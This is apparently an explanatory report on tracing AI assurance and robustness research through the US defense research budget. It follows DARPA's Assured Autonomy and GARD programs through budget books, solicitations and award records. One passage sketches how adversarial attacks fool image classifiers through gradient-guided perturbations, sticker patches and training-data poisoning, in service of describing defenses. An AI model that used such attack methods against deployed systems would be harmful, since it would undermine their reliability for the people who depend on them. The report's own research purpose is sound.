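# Finding AI assurance and test research in the US defense research budget

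## How the US defense research budget is laid out

The United States Department of Defense funds new technology through the part of its budget called research, development, test and evaluation, or RDT&E. The department is the largest supporter of federal research and development and accounted for half of the federal total in fiscal 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). For fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, the department asked Congress for $343.7 billion in RDT&E money. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), usually called the R-1, lists that request line by line. "Department of War" is a secondary name that the Department of Defense has used since an executive order of September 5, 2025.

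Some of the $343.7 billion pays for research on whether AI systems work, when they fail, and how to tell in advance. The department sorts its research money by the organization that spends it and by how close the work is to a fielded weapon, so no line in the R-1 shows the total for this research. The work is funded under lines with other names, and finding it takes some knowledge of how the budget is organized.

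Finding this research also requires a clear idea of what to look for. *AI assurance* is work that produces evidence that an AI system will behave acceptably in its intended use. For a drone whose software picks out military trucks in its camera feed, that evidence might be a documented case, backed by tests and analysis, for trusting the software over the terrain where a brigade plans to fly it. *Robustness* is a system's ability to keep working when inputs are unusual, degraded or deliberately manipulated. Robust software would still find a truck through dust, or after someone has painted a misleading pattern on its roof. *Verification* means checking a system against its written specification, such as by proving that the drone's flight software can never command a descent below a set altitude.

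*Test and evaluation* (T&E) means measuring a system's performance and judging whether it meets its requirements. The Pentagon divides T&E into two kinds. In developmental T&E, engineers test the system while its design can still change. For example, they run the recognizer on thousands of labeled images and send the errors to the programmers. In operational T&E, ordinary troops use the system under realistic conditions. For example, a unit flies the drone at night in an exercise with jamming, and evaluators judge whether it helped the unit.

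### Eight budget activities

The department assigns all ordinary RDT&E money to one of eight budget activities. Its *DoD 7000.14-R Financial Management Regulation Volume 2B, Chapter 5* (2012) describes these as "broad categories reflecting different types of RDT&E efforts." *235.001 Definitions*, a clause in the Pentagon's acquisition rules, defines "research and development" by pointing to the same list, so contracting officers and budget staff use the same terms. The descriptions below condense the regulation's own, as reproduced in Sargent's *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* (2022). The amounts come from the R-1 and combine every kind of money in the fiscal 2027 request.

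| Code | Name | What the money pays for | Request, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | Basic research | Study of fundamental phenomena, with no specific application in mind | 2.1 |
| 6.2 | Applied research | Study of ways to meet a recognized military need, short of developing a system | 6.1 |
| 6.3 | Advanced technology development | Components and prototypes for field experiments or simulated tests, to prove that a technology is feasible | 17.4 |
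| 6.4 | Advanced component development and prototypes | Evaluation of integrated technologies or prototype systems in a realistic operating environment | 103.8 |
| 6.5 | System development and demonstration | Engineering of a system against validated requirements, before full-rate production | 48.3 |
| 6.6 | Management support | Test ranges, laboratory upkeep, test aircraft and ships, studies | 13.6 |
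| 6.7 | Operational system development | Upgrades to systems already fielded or approved for full production | 132.8 |
| 6.8 | Software and digital technology pilot programs | Agile software work, from development through operation | 2.0 |

The department added the newest activity, 6.8, in its fiscal 2021 request. When Sargent wrote, the regulation still did not define it. The description comes from an email that the White House budget office sent to the Congressional Research Service.

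Activities 6.1 to 6.3 make up *science and technology*, or S&T. Analysts looking for research tend to start there, which is sensible for AI assurance. Mathematical research into why neural networks fail on unfamiliar inputs, with no weapon in mind, belongs in 6.1. Hardening image recognition for military use belongs in 6.2, and trying the method on a prototype drone belongs in 6.3. But the regulation puts initial operational testing of a nearly finished system in 6.5 and test ranges in 6.6, so a search limited to S&T misses most testing. Adding all of 6.6 also brings in the maintenance of aircraft and laboratories that have no connection with AI.

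The eight amounts in the table total $326.2 billion. The other $17.5 billion is in a separate fund for Golden Dome, the administration's missile defense program, where the activity codes have different meanings. In that fund, 01 means operation and maintenance, 02 means procurement, and 03 means research and development of any kind. The R-1 prints these codes in the same column as the ordinary ones, so adding up every row marked 01, 02 or 03 gives $43.2 billion for S&T instead of the correct $25.7 billion.

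### What a program element number reveals

Below the budget activities lies the *program element*, the numbered unit in which the department requests RDT&E money and Congress appropriates it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) explains how to read the numbers. Take 0603941D8Z, a line called Test & Evaluation Science & Technology:

- **06** is the major force program, one of twelve headings under which the Pentagon groups all its resources. Number 6 is research and development.
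- **03** is the category of research, here advanced technology development.
- **941** identifies this particular element.
- **D8Z** names the organization responsible, here the Office of the Secretary of Defense. (The Congressional Research Service lists this suffix as DZ; the R-1 prints D8Z.)

Other suffixes relevant to AI work include A for the Army, E for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research through programs of limited duration, and OTE for the Operational Test and Evaluation account, as in 0605118OTE. The suffix is a fair guide to who spends the money, but D8Z is less specific. Dozens of lines under the Secretary's office share it, as do the Golden Dome lines whose titles name the Army, the Air Force and DARPA.

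The digits are much less dependable as a guide to the stage of work. One example is 0604122D8Z, "JADC2 Development and Experimentation Activities." JADC2 stands for joint all-domain command and control, the effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons through shared data. The "04" suggests advanced component development, which is activity 4, but the Department of War's R-1 lists the element under activities 5 and 6 instead. The row under activity 5, system development, has $141.6 million in fiscal 2025. The row under activity 6, management support, has $271.6 million in fiscal 2025 and a request of $2.11 billion for fiscal 2027. Sorting by the digits would put all of this money under the wrong activity. A spreadsheet that treats the element number as unique may also drop one of the two rows.

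Other lines are exceptions too. A 5G wireless element, 0604011D8Z, appears under activities 4 and 7. Numbers that begin with 0605 are split between activity 5 and activity 6, which includes the line for developmental testing, 0605804D8Z. The third and fourth digits indicate the research category only in major force program 6, which accounts for $222.3 billion of the $343.7 billion request. They don't indicate it in the remaining $121.4 billion, which includes Special Operations Command's advanced technology line, 1160402BB. The "Act" column in the R-1 gives the budget activity directly, so it is the one to use.

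### From the account down to a named effort

The budget has four levels that matter here, and a different document covers each.

The top level of the budget is the appropriation, the account to which Congress gives money. These accounts are RDT&E for the Army, the Navy, the Air Force, the Space Force, and the defense-wide agencies, plus a small account for operational testing. The R-1 opens with totals for these accounts, then lists the unclassified program elements in each. Each program element has one row, with a title and amounts but no description. For example, the row for "DARPA Advanced Technology Development" (0603467E) shows a request of $1.57 billion. A reader can tell from the row who will spend the money and roughly how mature the technology is, but not what the technology is.

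Each agency defends its budget request to Congress in volumes called justification books. In these books, an exhibit called the R-2 describes one program element, including its purpose, its projects, and the yearly amount for each project. The R-2A describes a single project in more detail. It contains *program entries*, which are named efforts with at least a paragraph of description and often their own yearly amounts. A program entry is usually the smallest item for which an outsider can find a dollar amount. It is also the first level at which words such as "robustness" or "adversarial" are likely to appear, so keyword searches use this text.

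This layout makes weapons easier to find than qualities of weapons, such as reliability. An older edition of the Department of Defense's *DoD Financial Management Regulation Volume 2B, Chapter 5* required each major new system to have its own program element, so that all of that system's funding would be in one place. An analyst can therefore look up a missile by name. Reliability applies to many systems, so the money for it is spread across the laboratories, weapons and test ranges that need it.

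Within S&T, the Army has three program elements with "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" in their titles, one each for basic research, applied research and advanced technology. Congress gave them a total of $68.2 million for fiscal 2026, but the Army requested nothing for any of them for fiscal 2027. It may have ended the work or moved the same projects into lines with broader titles. The R-1 doesn't show which happened, but the R-2 exhibits might.

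### Actual, enacted and requested money

Each row of the fiscal 2027 R-1 has seven columns of figures, in thousands of dollars. The columns differ in how certain the funding is.

The fiscal 2025 column gives actuals, the amounts recorded after the year ended. These can differ from the amounts Congress enacted because the department moves money during the year. For example, DARPA's line for small-business research, 0605502E, has $130.1 million in the 2025 column and nothing in any later one. The department fills such lines during the year by taking a share from other program elements, so a program's actual figure can be lower than its enacted one even when nobody has cut the program.

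Three columns cover fiscal 2026: the enacted discretionary amount, a "spend plan" for money from Public Law 119-21, and the total. Three more cover fiscal 2027: a discretionary request, a mandatory request, and the total. Congress provides discretionary money through the yearly appropriations acts. Mandatory money comes from other laws, as the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) explains. For defense in these two years, that has meant reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by simple majority. Public Law 119-21, the 2025 reconciliation law, gave national defense about $152 billion.

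When Congress passes a regular appropriations act, an explanatory statement normally ties the money to individual budget lines. The 2025 reconciliation law had no such statement and funded broad purposes and particular weapons instead of accounts. The department then decided how to divide the money among its program elements, which explains the heading "spend plan." Such plans can change considerably. In its fiscal 2026 request, the department assigned $37 billion of the reconciliation money to RDT&E, according to the *Defense Primer* of January 2026. By April 2026, the R-1 listed $65.5 billion, including $21.1 billion for Golden Dome.

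For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $350 billion in mandatory defense money, including $124.9 billion for RDT&E. Jules W. Hurst III, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, told reporters that the department wanted the mandatory money for one-time increases and for more freedom over when to commit funds. The request depends on a reconciliation law that Congress has not passed. In July 2026 House Republicans proposed a framework with $60 billion for defense, and the House adopted the resolution by two votes, but the Senate held no vote before the November elections (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*). On November 18 the Senate majority leader was still unsure that his party had the votes (CBS News, *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass*). Democrats take control of Congress in January.

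Some of the mandatory money may instead come through regular appropriations. According to *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its own bill, the committee moved nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested as mandatory into discretionary funds. That bill isn't final either. In *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) wrote on December 3 that government funding would run out on December 11, with the full-year defense budget still unsettled. Every fiscal 2027 figure is therefore a request, and the mandatory ones are the least certain.

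The importance of mandatory funding varies by budget line. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, number 0604539D8Z, had $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. Its fiscal 2027 request is $54.6 billion, and all but $1 billion of that is mandatory. This line accounts for 43 percent of the mandatory money in RDT&E and a little over half of the $102.5 billion that the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists under next-generation technology and autonomy. An estimate of AI assurance spending that applied a fixed percentage to autonomy programs would therefore depend heavily on whether the reconciliation bill passes. In contrast, only $0.5 billion of the $25.7 billion for S&T is mandatory, so most of the research lines would be nearly the same size with or without reconciliation.

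### The size of the whole, and what falls outside it

The request is for $343.7 billion, up from $143.3 billion in actual RDT&E for fiscal 2025. Most of the increase is in prototypes and operational systems. The *Defense Primer* put S&T at 13 percent of RDT&E in fiscal 2025, and in the fiscal 2027 request it is about 7.5 percent. The drop is largely due to the mandatory money, because S&T is 11.5 percent of the discretionary request alone. When an official cites growth in "defense research," it helps to check which of these totals has grown.

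Classified programs account for $58.7 billion, which is 17 percent of the request and more than twice the S&T total. In the Department of War's table they appear as rows numbered 999999999 and titled "Classified Programs," with a budget activity and an amount. The Space Force has $17.3 billion in one such row, under operational system development. The public budget books don't describe this work, so searching them can't establish whether any of it concerns the reliability of AI. Some of it probably does, since much intelligence work consists of sorting images and signals. But outsiders can't tell how much, so even a careful count of the public lines gives at best a minimum.

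Other money for AI assurance and testing falls outside RDT&E. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* treats operation and maintenance, procurement, and RDT&E as separate functional areas. Procurement buys finished equipment, and the department requested $413.1 billion for it in fiscal 2027. Operation and maintenance pays for running the forces from day to day. If a command uses operation and maintenance funds to hire a contractor to watch a deployed model for errors, the contract is AI assurance, but it does not appear in the R-1. The same is true of acceptance tests that a service buys along with the equipment.

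The RDT&E total also includes $1.1 billion of operation and maintenance and $2.1 billion of procurement in the Golden Dome fund, and the software pilots in activity 6.8 may spend their money on buying and running software as well as writing it. About $1.1 billion of research money, most of it medical, is in other parts of the defense appropriations and does not count toward the $343.7 billion. These sums are small compared with the total but large compared with a single research program on AI reliability, which may cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year.

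## Assured Autonomy and GARD: two DARPA programs followed through the budget books

Assured Autonomy and Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) were DARPA programs of about that size. Assured Autonomy began in 2017 and looked for ways to show that machines controlled by learned software are safe. GARD began in 2019 and looked for ways to defend AI systems against attempts to fool them. Both closely fit the definitions of AI assurance and robustness. Because their names and purposes are already known, the programs are a good test of which searches of the budget books work.

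### Assurance for machines that keep learning

Engineers usually determine whether an aircraft or vehicle is safe before it enters service, by following a safety standard during design and then testing the finished product. DARPA's web page *Assured Autonomy* explains that this approach is a poor fit for machines that learn, because the standards were mostly meant for systems with a human operator and current methods assume that a system stops changing once it is deployed.

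Machine learning creates a further problem even when the software stays fixed. Developers use it because they can't write a correct algorithm for every situation a vehicle might meet. They train a neural network on examples instead, but *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* points out that the examples can't cover every situation either. ALC comes from Vanderbilt University, one of the universities that worked on this problem.

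DARPA's answer was *continual assurance*, in which engineers make a provisional case for safety at design time, then keep checking and revising it while the machine operates. Route Fifty's *Self-improvement for autonomous systems* (2017) reported the program's launch that August, just after DARPA held a meeting for prospective applicants.

The work at design time was largely verification. One team, from Collins Aerospace, Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, described its approach on the Assured Autonomy program's website. The team wrote a formal contract for each component, stating what the component may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee if those assumptions hold. For example, the truck-spotting drone's flight controller might have to keep the drone at least 10 meters from any building, provided the position estimate is within 2 meters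 of the truth. If every component meets its contract and the contracts fit together, the whole drone is safe, and nobody has to analyze all the software at once.

The learned component is the hardest part to verify. Suppose a neural network estimates the drone's position from camera images. Proving that the estimate is always within 2 meters of the true position would require a mathematical description of every image the camera could capture, which no one has. Engineers can prove narrower claims, such as that a slight change in brightness never moves the estimate by more than a few centimeters.

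Runtime monitors are meant to cover some of what the proofs leave out. A monitor is a small program that checks, during operation, whether the assumptions behind the proofs still hold. DARPA's plans for fiscal 2020 included monitors to detect when the operating environment drifts from the training data. If the drone was trained to navigate over dry farmland and then flies over snow, a monitor could detect that the images differ from the training images and switch to a simpler controller that climbs and heads home.

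The third element was the *assurance case*, a structured argument that connects a claim about safety to the evidence for it. Engineers normally write this document once. The Collins team wanted assurance cases that a computer could check and that covered behavior both at design time and in operation. If a monitor found that the drone's position estimate had become unreliable, every claim that depended on it would lose its support, and the operator could see which claims those were.

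There is little public evidence of how well this worked. The first phase lasted 18 months and included a collaboration between Boeing and the University of California, Berkeley. ExecutiveBiz's *Industry-University Research Teams Explore Autonomous Tech Safety Methods Under DARPA Program* reported DARPA's view that participants had shown signs of progress, but this is the sponsor's own assessment and includes no measurements. A useful result would give the number of test runs, how often the vehicle left its safe region with and without the monitor, and how often the monitor raised a false alarm. False alarms matter because a monitor that sends the drone home at every change in the light would stop it from doing its job, even while keeping it safe.

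DARPA intended the results to remain available as software after the program ended. According to the Assured Autonomy tools portal, the teams would concentrate on problems with military autonomous vehicles but publish tools that commercial developers could also use. *Assured Learning*, a web page from Galois, a software company that took part, mentions uses in the air, on the ground and at sea. The tools' publication isn't evidence that any weapons program has adopted them.

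### Defenses against deliberate deception

GARD dealt with adversaries who try to deceive AI systems. DARPA's announcement of the program (2019) gave the example of a stop sign that someone had altered slightly. A person could still read it, but a self-driving car's software took it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, said a sticker on a tank could make the software classify the tank as a school bus.

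In the simplest attack on a classifier *f*, which assigns a label *f(x)* to an image *x*, the attacker looks for a small change *δ* for which *f(x + δ)* differs from *f(x)*. An attacker who has a copy of the network can calculate which pixel changes push it fastest toward the wrong label, and apply those. A sticker attack confines the change to one patch but allows any pattern inside it. Attackers can also act earlier by poisoning the training data, which SoS-VO's *Supply Chain Dilemmas* (2021), a set of slides that summarizes GARD, includes among the possible attacks.

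Many researchers had proposed defenses before GARD, but these kept failing. The budget text quoted by DefenseScoop attributes this to "a focus on individual attack methods" and weak testing methods. For example, a developer might train a recognizer on images altered by one known attack and publish results showing that it now resists that attack, but the next attacker could use a different one. DARPA's program web page, *GARD*, adds that attacks needed less and less knowledge of the target system.

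Researchers can also try to prove robustness instead of testing it attack by attack. Such a proof shows that a model's output stays the same, *f(x + δ) = f(x)*, for every change *δ* to the input *x* up to some size *ε*, so it covers all attacks within that limit, including ones nobody has invented yet. It doesn't cover larger changes, so a guarantee against faint noise across a whole image doesn't protect against a bright sticker. According to Maryland Today, a GARD team at the University of Maryland wanted defenses with both good test results and mathematical guarantees against certain attacks. The team also worked on the theory of why learned systems are vulnerable.

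The other main product was a shared testbed. When each research group chooses its own attacks and images, their results can't be compared, and a group has little reason to look hard for an attack that breaks its own defense. DARPA planned to test defenses through challenge problems, simulated attacks and open competitions. A fair test lets the attacker study the defense first. It also reports accuracy both on ordinary images and under attack, since a defense may improve one while reducing the other.

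DARPA had released the evaluation tools to the public by January 2022, when Hunter (2022) wrote about them in *DARPA Releases GARD Program to Help Strengthen AI Against Attacks*, published by the government technology publication MeriTalk. In the article, program manager Bruce Draper compared releasing the tools with cryptography, where open attempts to break a method have improved it.

In March 2024 Turek called GARD's defenses "state-of-the-art", but DefenseScoop's account of his remarks includes no success rates. The program had produced open-source tools, including some algorithms developed with Google researchers, and had passed part of its work to the CDAO. Intel led another GARD team with the Georgia Institute of Technology. A photograph Intel published shows a patterned T-shirt confusing an AI system, which illustrates the problem but not a defense against it.

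### Finding Assured Autonomy in the fiscal 2019 book

DARPA published its fiscal 2019 justification book in February 2018. The part for program element 0602303E, DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018), is 29 pages long. The element's title is "Information & Communications Technology," and the request was $395.3 million, divided among three projects:

| Project | Title in the fiscal 2019 book | Fiscal 2019 request, $ million |
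|---|---|---|
| IT-02 | High Productivity, High-Performance Responsive Architectures | 55.9 |
| IT-03 | Information Assurance and Survivability | 259.4 |
| IT-04 | Language Understanding and Symbiotic Automation | 80.1 |

A note near the front attributes a $15.0 million increase to "new start programs addressing artificial intelligence and human-machine collaboration" in IT-03 and IT-04. Someone looking for AI assurance research would probably open IT-03 first, because "assurance" is in its title.

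Counting all of project IT-03 as AI assurance would overstate Assured Autonomy's budget by a factor of 14. "Information assurance" is an older name for protecting computers and data, and the 14 programs with fiscal 2019 money in IT-03 deal with subjects such as attacks on the power grid, botnets and privacy. Only one of them was due to start in 2019. It would protect command and communications networks, and its description doesn't mention AI.

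Assured Autonomy is in IT-04, after a program on translating languages that have few available linguists. Its budget is $14.7 million for fiscal 2018 and $18.0 million for fiscal 2019, less than 5 percent of the program element. DARPA describes it as an outgrowth of Explainable Artificial Intelligence, which was developing AI systems that can give reasons for their conclusions. DARPA promises "continual assurance of learning-enabled autonomous systems." It planned for the teams to write initial algorithms and verification tools in 2018 and apply the technology to several autonomous platforms in 2019.

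A search of program element titles for "AI," "autonomy," "assurance," "robustness," "safety" or "test" would therefore have missed the program. A search of project titles would have led to the wrong project, IT-03. Only the program entries contain the right words. An analyst could still have narrowed the search a year earlier, because DARPA's *RDT&E Project Justification* (2017), from the fiscal 2018 book, announced new machine learning programs in IT-02 and IT-04 three months before the press reported the launch of Assured Autonomy.

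Searching the full text also has problems. In the same book, a program in IT-03 on fighting botnets included planned work to verify the correctness of autonomous software agents and make their behavior safe and reliable. This is AI assurance, but it is one item in a $21.0 million program with a different main purpose, and the book gives no separate amount for it.

IT-02 included Adversarial AI for RF, a $9.0 million program on radio-frequency systems that was to protect military AI from inputs designed to cause errors and to increase "AI system reliability and safety." The note at the front of the book doesn't list IT-02 among the projects with new AI programs. A year later, the program was gone from IT-02, along with its fiscal 2019 amount. GARD has a similar aim, but according to its own entry it came from a different program, Lifelong Learning Machines. DARPA may have moved, renamed or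 dropped Adversarial AI for RF.

The electronic version of the book is also worth searching because it includes an XML file with some text that the printed pages lack. For example, the printed entry for the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, a radio competition, gives only plans for 2018 and 2019, but the XML file also lists what the organizers did in 2017.

### How the amounts changed from one book to the next

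The fiscal 2020 book came out in March 2019. In DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) for 0602303E, IT-03 has become "Cyber Security" and IT-04 has become "Artificial Intelligence and Human-Machine Symbiosis." The misleading word "assurance" no longer appears in the titles, and Assured Autonomy is now in a project with AI in its title, though the program's description is almost word for word the same. A count by project title would therefore show a sudden jump in DARPA's AI research, part of it due only to the new name.

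The amounts also changed, as the table shows. It includes GARD for comparison.

| Program and book | Fiscal 2018, $ million | Fiscal 2019, $ million | Fiscal 2020, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assured Autonomy, fiscal 2019 book | 14.700 | 18.020 | Not covered |
| Assured Autonomy, fiscal 2020 book | 15.700 | 17.520 | 25.550 |
| GARD, fiscal 2020 book | None | 6.100 | 17.244 |

The fiscal 2018 amount for Assured Autonomy rose by $1.0 million, although the program element as a whole lost $13.2 million that year to small-business research. The fiscal 2019 amount fell by $0.5 million, although the element gained. Congress had added $25.0 million to IT-04 for AI research, but DARPA kept this in a separate entry with its own plans. So an analyst can't estimate a program's funding by scaling it with its program element. It is safest to take each year's figure from the latest book that covers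 that year.

By that rule, Assured Autonomy had $58.8 million from fiscal 2018 through 2020, though the $25.6 million for fiscal 2020 is only a request. Actual fiscal 2020 spending for the whole program element was $416.9 million, about 6 percent less than DARPA had requested, according to the yearly totals in HigherGov's *Information & Communications Technology*, a page from a commercial database of government spending. The totals don't show which programs accounted for the difference.

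The $58.8 million isn't the program's full cost either. The fiscal 2020 book gives projections through fiscal 2024 only for whole projects, so amounts for Assured Autonomy after 2020 have to come from later books. The program may have continued for some time, since the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, had a page on it in May 2022. That page, *Assured Autonomy* (2022), lists DARPA as the sponsor, so it is no reason to add test-office money to the total.

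### GARD in a different program element

DARPA put GARD in basic research, under program element 0601101E, "Defense Research Sciences," in project CCS-02, "Math and Computer Sciences." Neither title mentions AI or robustness. Someone who had found Assured Autonomy might look for GARD nearby, because DARPA's Information Innovation Office issued the call for GARD proposals and the subject, defending software against attack, would suit the "Cyber Security" project.

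DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) describes, under program element 0601101E, a program to make AI "more robust in the presence of deceptive data and adversarial attack." In fiscal 2019, researchers would identify causes of vulnerability and find ways to measure robustness. In fiscal 2020, they would develop defenses and begin building the testbed. The $17.2 million request for fiscal 2020 was 4 percent of the program element.

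The placement makes some sense because the first task was to find out why learned systems are vulnerable. But GARD was also supposed to produce working defenses and a testbed, which look more like applied research. A program's budget activity seems to be a better guide to where the program started than to everything it produced. An analyst who searched only applied research for practical defenses would have missed GARD.

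The entry also refers to techniques "developed under RAIAD," an acronym it never explains. RAIAD is probably an earlier working name for GARD that someone forgot to replace. If so, searching for "GARD" would miss drafts and planning documents from before the launch, so it helps to search for a program's purpose as well as its name.

Other entries in the two program elements are borderline cases of AI assurance. Accelerating Artificial Intelligence, a $24.1 million request in IT-04 for fiscal 2020, covered the robustness of AI systems, automated approval of military software, and technology to restore movement to patients with damage to the central nervous system. DARPA gave one amount for all of this work, so an analyst could count the whole program, none of it or a guessed fraction. That choice would change the total almost as much as including or omitting Assured Autonomy.

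DefenseScoop reports figures from later budget books for GARD's last years. DARPA requested $10 million for fiscal 2024 and nothing for fiscal 2025, because the program was ending. The article doesn't identify the program element. The amounts for fiscal 2019, 2020 and 2024 total $33.3 million. This total leaves out fiscal 2021 through 2023, when much of the research was probably under way, and those amounts have to come from the corresponding budget books.

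### From the budget entry to a contract and a paper

The budget entry doesn't list the companies and universities that receive the money. A reader trying to identify them can look next for the solicitation, the public call for proposals.

DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, dated February 12, 2019, is numbered HR001119S0026. The first six characters identify DARPA's contracting office, 19 is the fiscal year, S marks a solicitation and 0026 is a serial number. The solicitation adds to the budget entry a number to search for and a program description written for prospective applicants. Solicitations don't usually name the program element, so readers need the program's name to match this document to the budget entry.

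*DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*, an announcement from the University of Maryland's computing institute, UMIACS, describes a four-year project led by Tom Goldstein, which Maryland Today identifies as part of GARD. Spread evenly, $3.1 million is about $0.8 million a year, or less than 5 percent of the fiscal 2020 request. Intel described its award as a four-year, "multimillion-dollar" effort, which is too vague to include in a total. Such announcements help identify participants, but universities and companies choose what to publicize, so a list built from them is likely to be incomplete.

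An official award record is more dependable. Every federal contract or grant has an identifying number, and anyone can look it up in USAspending, the government's public database of awards. The record gives the recipient, the dates and the amounts committed so far. Finding the number can take some care:

- Contracts and grants are separate categories in the database. UMIACS calls the Maryland award a grant, so a search limited to contracts might miss it.
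- DARPA often has another organization, such as the Air Force Research Laboratory, sign and manage its awards. A search for awards signed by DARPA would miss these.
- A prime contractor's record covers the whole award. The share that goes to a partner, such as Georgia Tech in Intel's project, may appear only in separate reports on subawards, if at all.

An award record identifies the Treasury account that the money came from, but not the program element. For DARPA's research, the account is defense-wide RDT&E, which also funds the Missile Defense Agency and many offices under the Secretary of Defense. Someone who finds the Maryland award in the database therefore can't tell from the account that the money came from "Defense Research Sciences." They can trace the award to that program element only by the program's name, if the award's description includes it.

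Even a complete list of awards wouldn't add up to the amount in the budget entry. RDT&E money is available for new commitments for two years, so an award signed in fiscal 2020 may use fiscal 2019 funds. A program's budget can also pay for government laboratories and technical advisers that don't appear among its research awards.

The last document is the published paper. Researchers usually acknowledge their funding at the end, often with the program's name and the award number, so a paper can be the best place to start. A reader who finds a paper on robust image recognition can use the number to look up the award, then search the budget books for the program's name. The number for the Maryland award is still missing. With it, a reader could connect the university's announcement to the federal record and to the papers from Goldstein's group.

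A paper also reports what the researchers found, which none of the financial records contain. Papers are a poor guide to cost because many acknowledge several sponsors without showing which work each one funded, and one award can support dozens of papers. If an acknowledgment gives only an award number, the reader has to look for the program in the award record, which may not name it either.

### What came after

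DARPA continued to fund both lines of work under other names. In June 2022 it sought proposals for Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR). DARPA (2022) explained that learned systems lack transparency and robustness, while systems built on explicit rules can be assured but perform poorly in the real world. ANSR would combine the two, changing the AI system itself to make it easier to assure, whereas Assured Autonomy had mostly tried to add proofs and monitors to neural networks.

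A newer program, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), also deals with attacks on AI, as GARD did. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, an article in the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems to develop ways of finding weaknesses in AI that the military has already deployed. The article describes a lack of effective methods for doing this. So five years of GARD and a public testbed had not settled how to evaluate a deployed system.

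HigherGov's summary of 0602303E describes later work in IT-04 on "hybrid neuro-symbolic AI for trustworthy autonomy" and on the robustness of battlefield AI, which closely matches both programs. If the robustness work is SABER, DARPA's deception research had moved from basic to applied, and an analyst who followed only GARD's old project would have missed the move.

Both program elements then dropped to zero in the fiscal 2026 request. Congress had provided $364.8 million for 0602303E in fiscal 2025, and HigherGov's *Defense Research Sciences* lists $293.1 million for 0601101E in the same year. DARPA had moved its programs to new program elements rather than stopping the research, so a search under the old numbers ends in 2025.

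## DARPA's program elements after the fiscal 2026 renumbering

DARPA retired thirteen program elements together, including the ones that contained Assured Autonomy and GARD. The thirteen funded all of the agency's science and technology in fiscal 2025, $4.14 billion of DARPA's $4.41 billion total, and have no money in any later year. Eight new program elements with different numbers, titles and boundaries replaced them in fiscal 2026, and one of the eight lasted only a year.

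DARPA's total budget kept rising, but a chart of any single budget line doesn't show this. HigherGov's yearly figures for Defense Research Sciences, which used to fund GARD, start at $293.3 million in fiscal 2014, peak at $449.3 million in 2021 and fall to zero in 2026. HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities*, which covers the line that took over DARPA's basic research, lists zero for twelve years and then a request for $360.5 million.

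### The old and new lines side by side

The amounts below come from the Department of War's fiscal 2027 R-1. The fiscal 2026 column includes money from the 2025 reconciliation law, and the fiscal 2027 column shows requested amounts.

| Activity | Line | Title | Fiscal 2025, $ million | Fiscal 2026, $ million | Fiscal 2027, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | 0601101E | Defense Research Sciences | 280.0 | – | – |
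| 6.1 | 0601117E | Basic Operational Medical Research Science | 86.3 | – | – |
| 6.1 | **0601122E** | **Emerging Opportunities** | – | 357.6 | 387.6 |
| 6.2 | 0602115E | Biomedical Technology | 128.3 | – | – |
| 6.2 | 0602303E | Information & Communications Technology | 353.0 | – | – |
| 6.2 | 0602702E | Tactical Technology | 112.7 | – | – |
| 6.2 | 0602715E | Materials and Biological Technology | 304.7 | – | – |
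| 6.2 | 0602716E | Electronics Technology | 621.1 | – | – |
| 6.2 | **0602023E** | **Access and Awareness** | – | 105.3 | 110.1 |
| 6.2 | **0602024E** | **Warfighting Performance** | – | 395.2 | 364.1 |
| 6.2 | **0602025E** | **Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics** | – | 1,568.4 | 1,624.5 |
| 6.2 | **0602026E** | **Effects** | – | 13.7 | – |
| 6.3 | 0603286E | Advanced Aerospace Systems | 241.5 | – | – |
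| 6.3 | 0603287E | Space Programs and Technology | 175.1 | – | – |
| 6.3 | 0603739E | Advanced Electronics Technologies | 148.4 | – | – |
| 6.3 | 0603760E | Command, Control and Communications Systems | 591.0 | – | – |
| 6.3 | 0603766E | Network-Centric Warfare Technology | 839.0 | – | – |
| 6.3 | 0603767E | Sensor Technology | 259.3 | – | – |
| 6.3 | **0603467E** | **DARPA Advanced Technology Development** | – | 1,618.1 | 1,568.1 |
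| 6.3 | **0603468E** | **Advanced Complex Systems** | – | 263.5 | 540.4 |
| 6.3 | **0603469E** | **Advanced Enabling Technologies** | – | 337.5 | 331.0 |
| 6.6 | Three lines | Management support | 268.7 | 129.3 | 113.5 |
| | | **DARPA total** | **4,409.0** | **4,788.5** | **5,039.4** |

Most of the old titles named a kind of technology, such as electronics or sensors. Several of the new ones name a military goal, and others, such as "Advanced Complex Systems," could describe almost anything DARPA funds. A spreadsheet that matches on titles could also continue DARPA's funding series with Army figures, without any warning. "Defense Research Sciences" still appears in the fiscal 2027 R-1 with a request of $215.3 million, but that is the Army's line, 0601102A, which has always had the same title as DARPA's.

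The renumbering kept the same budget activities, so their totals allow a rough comparison of funding before and after it. Basic research is the easiest to compare because one new line replaced two old ones. The two old lines total $366.2 million for fiscal 2025, followed by $357.6 million and then $387.6 million for the new line.

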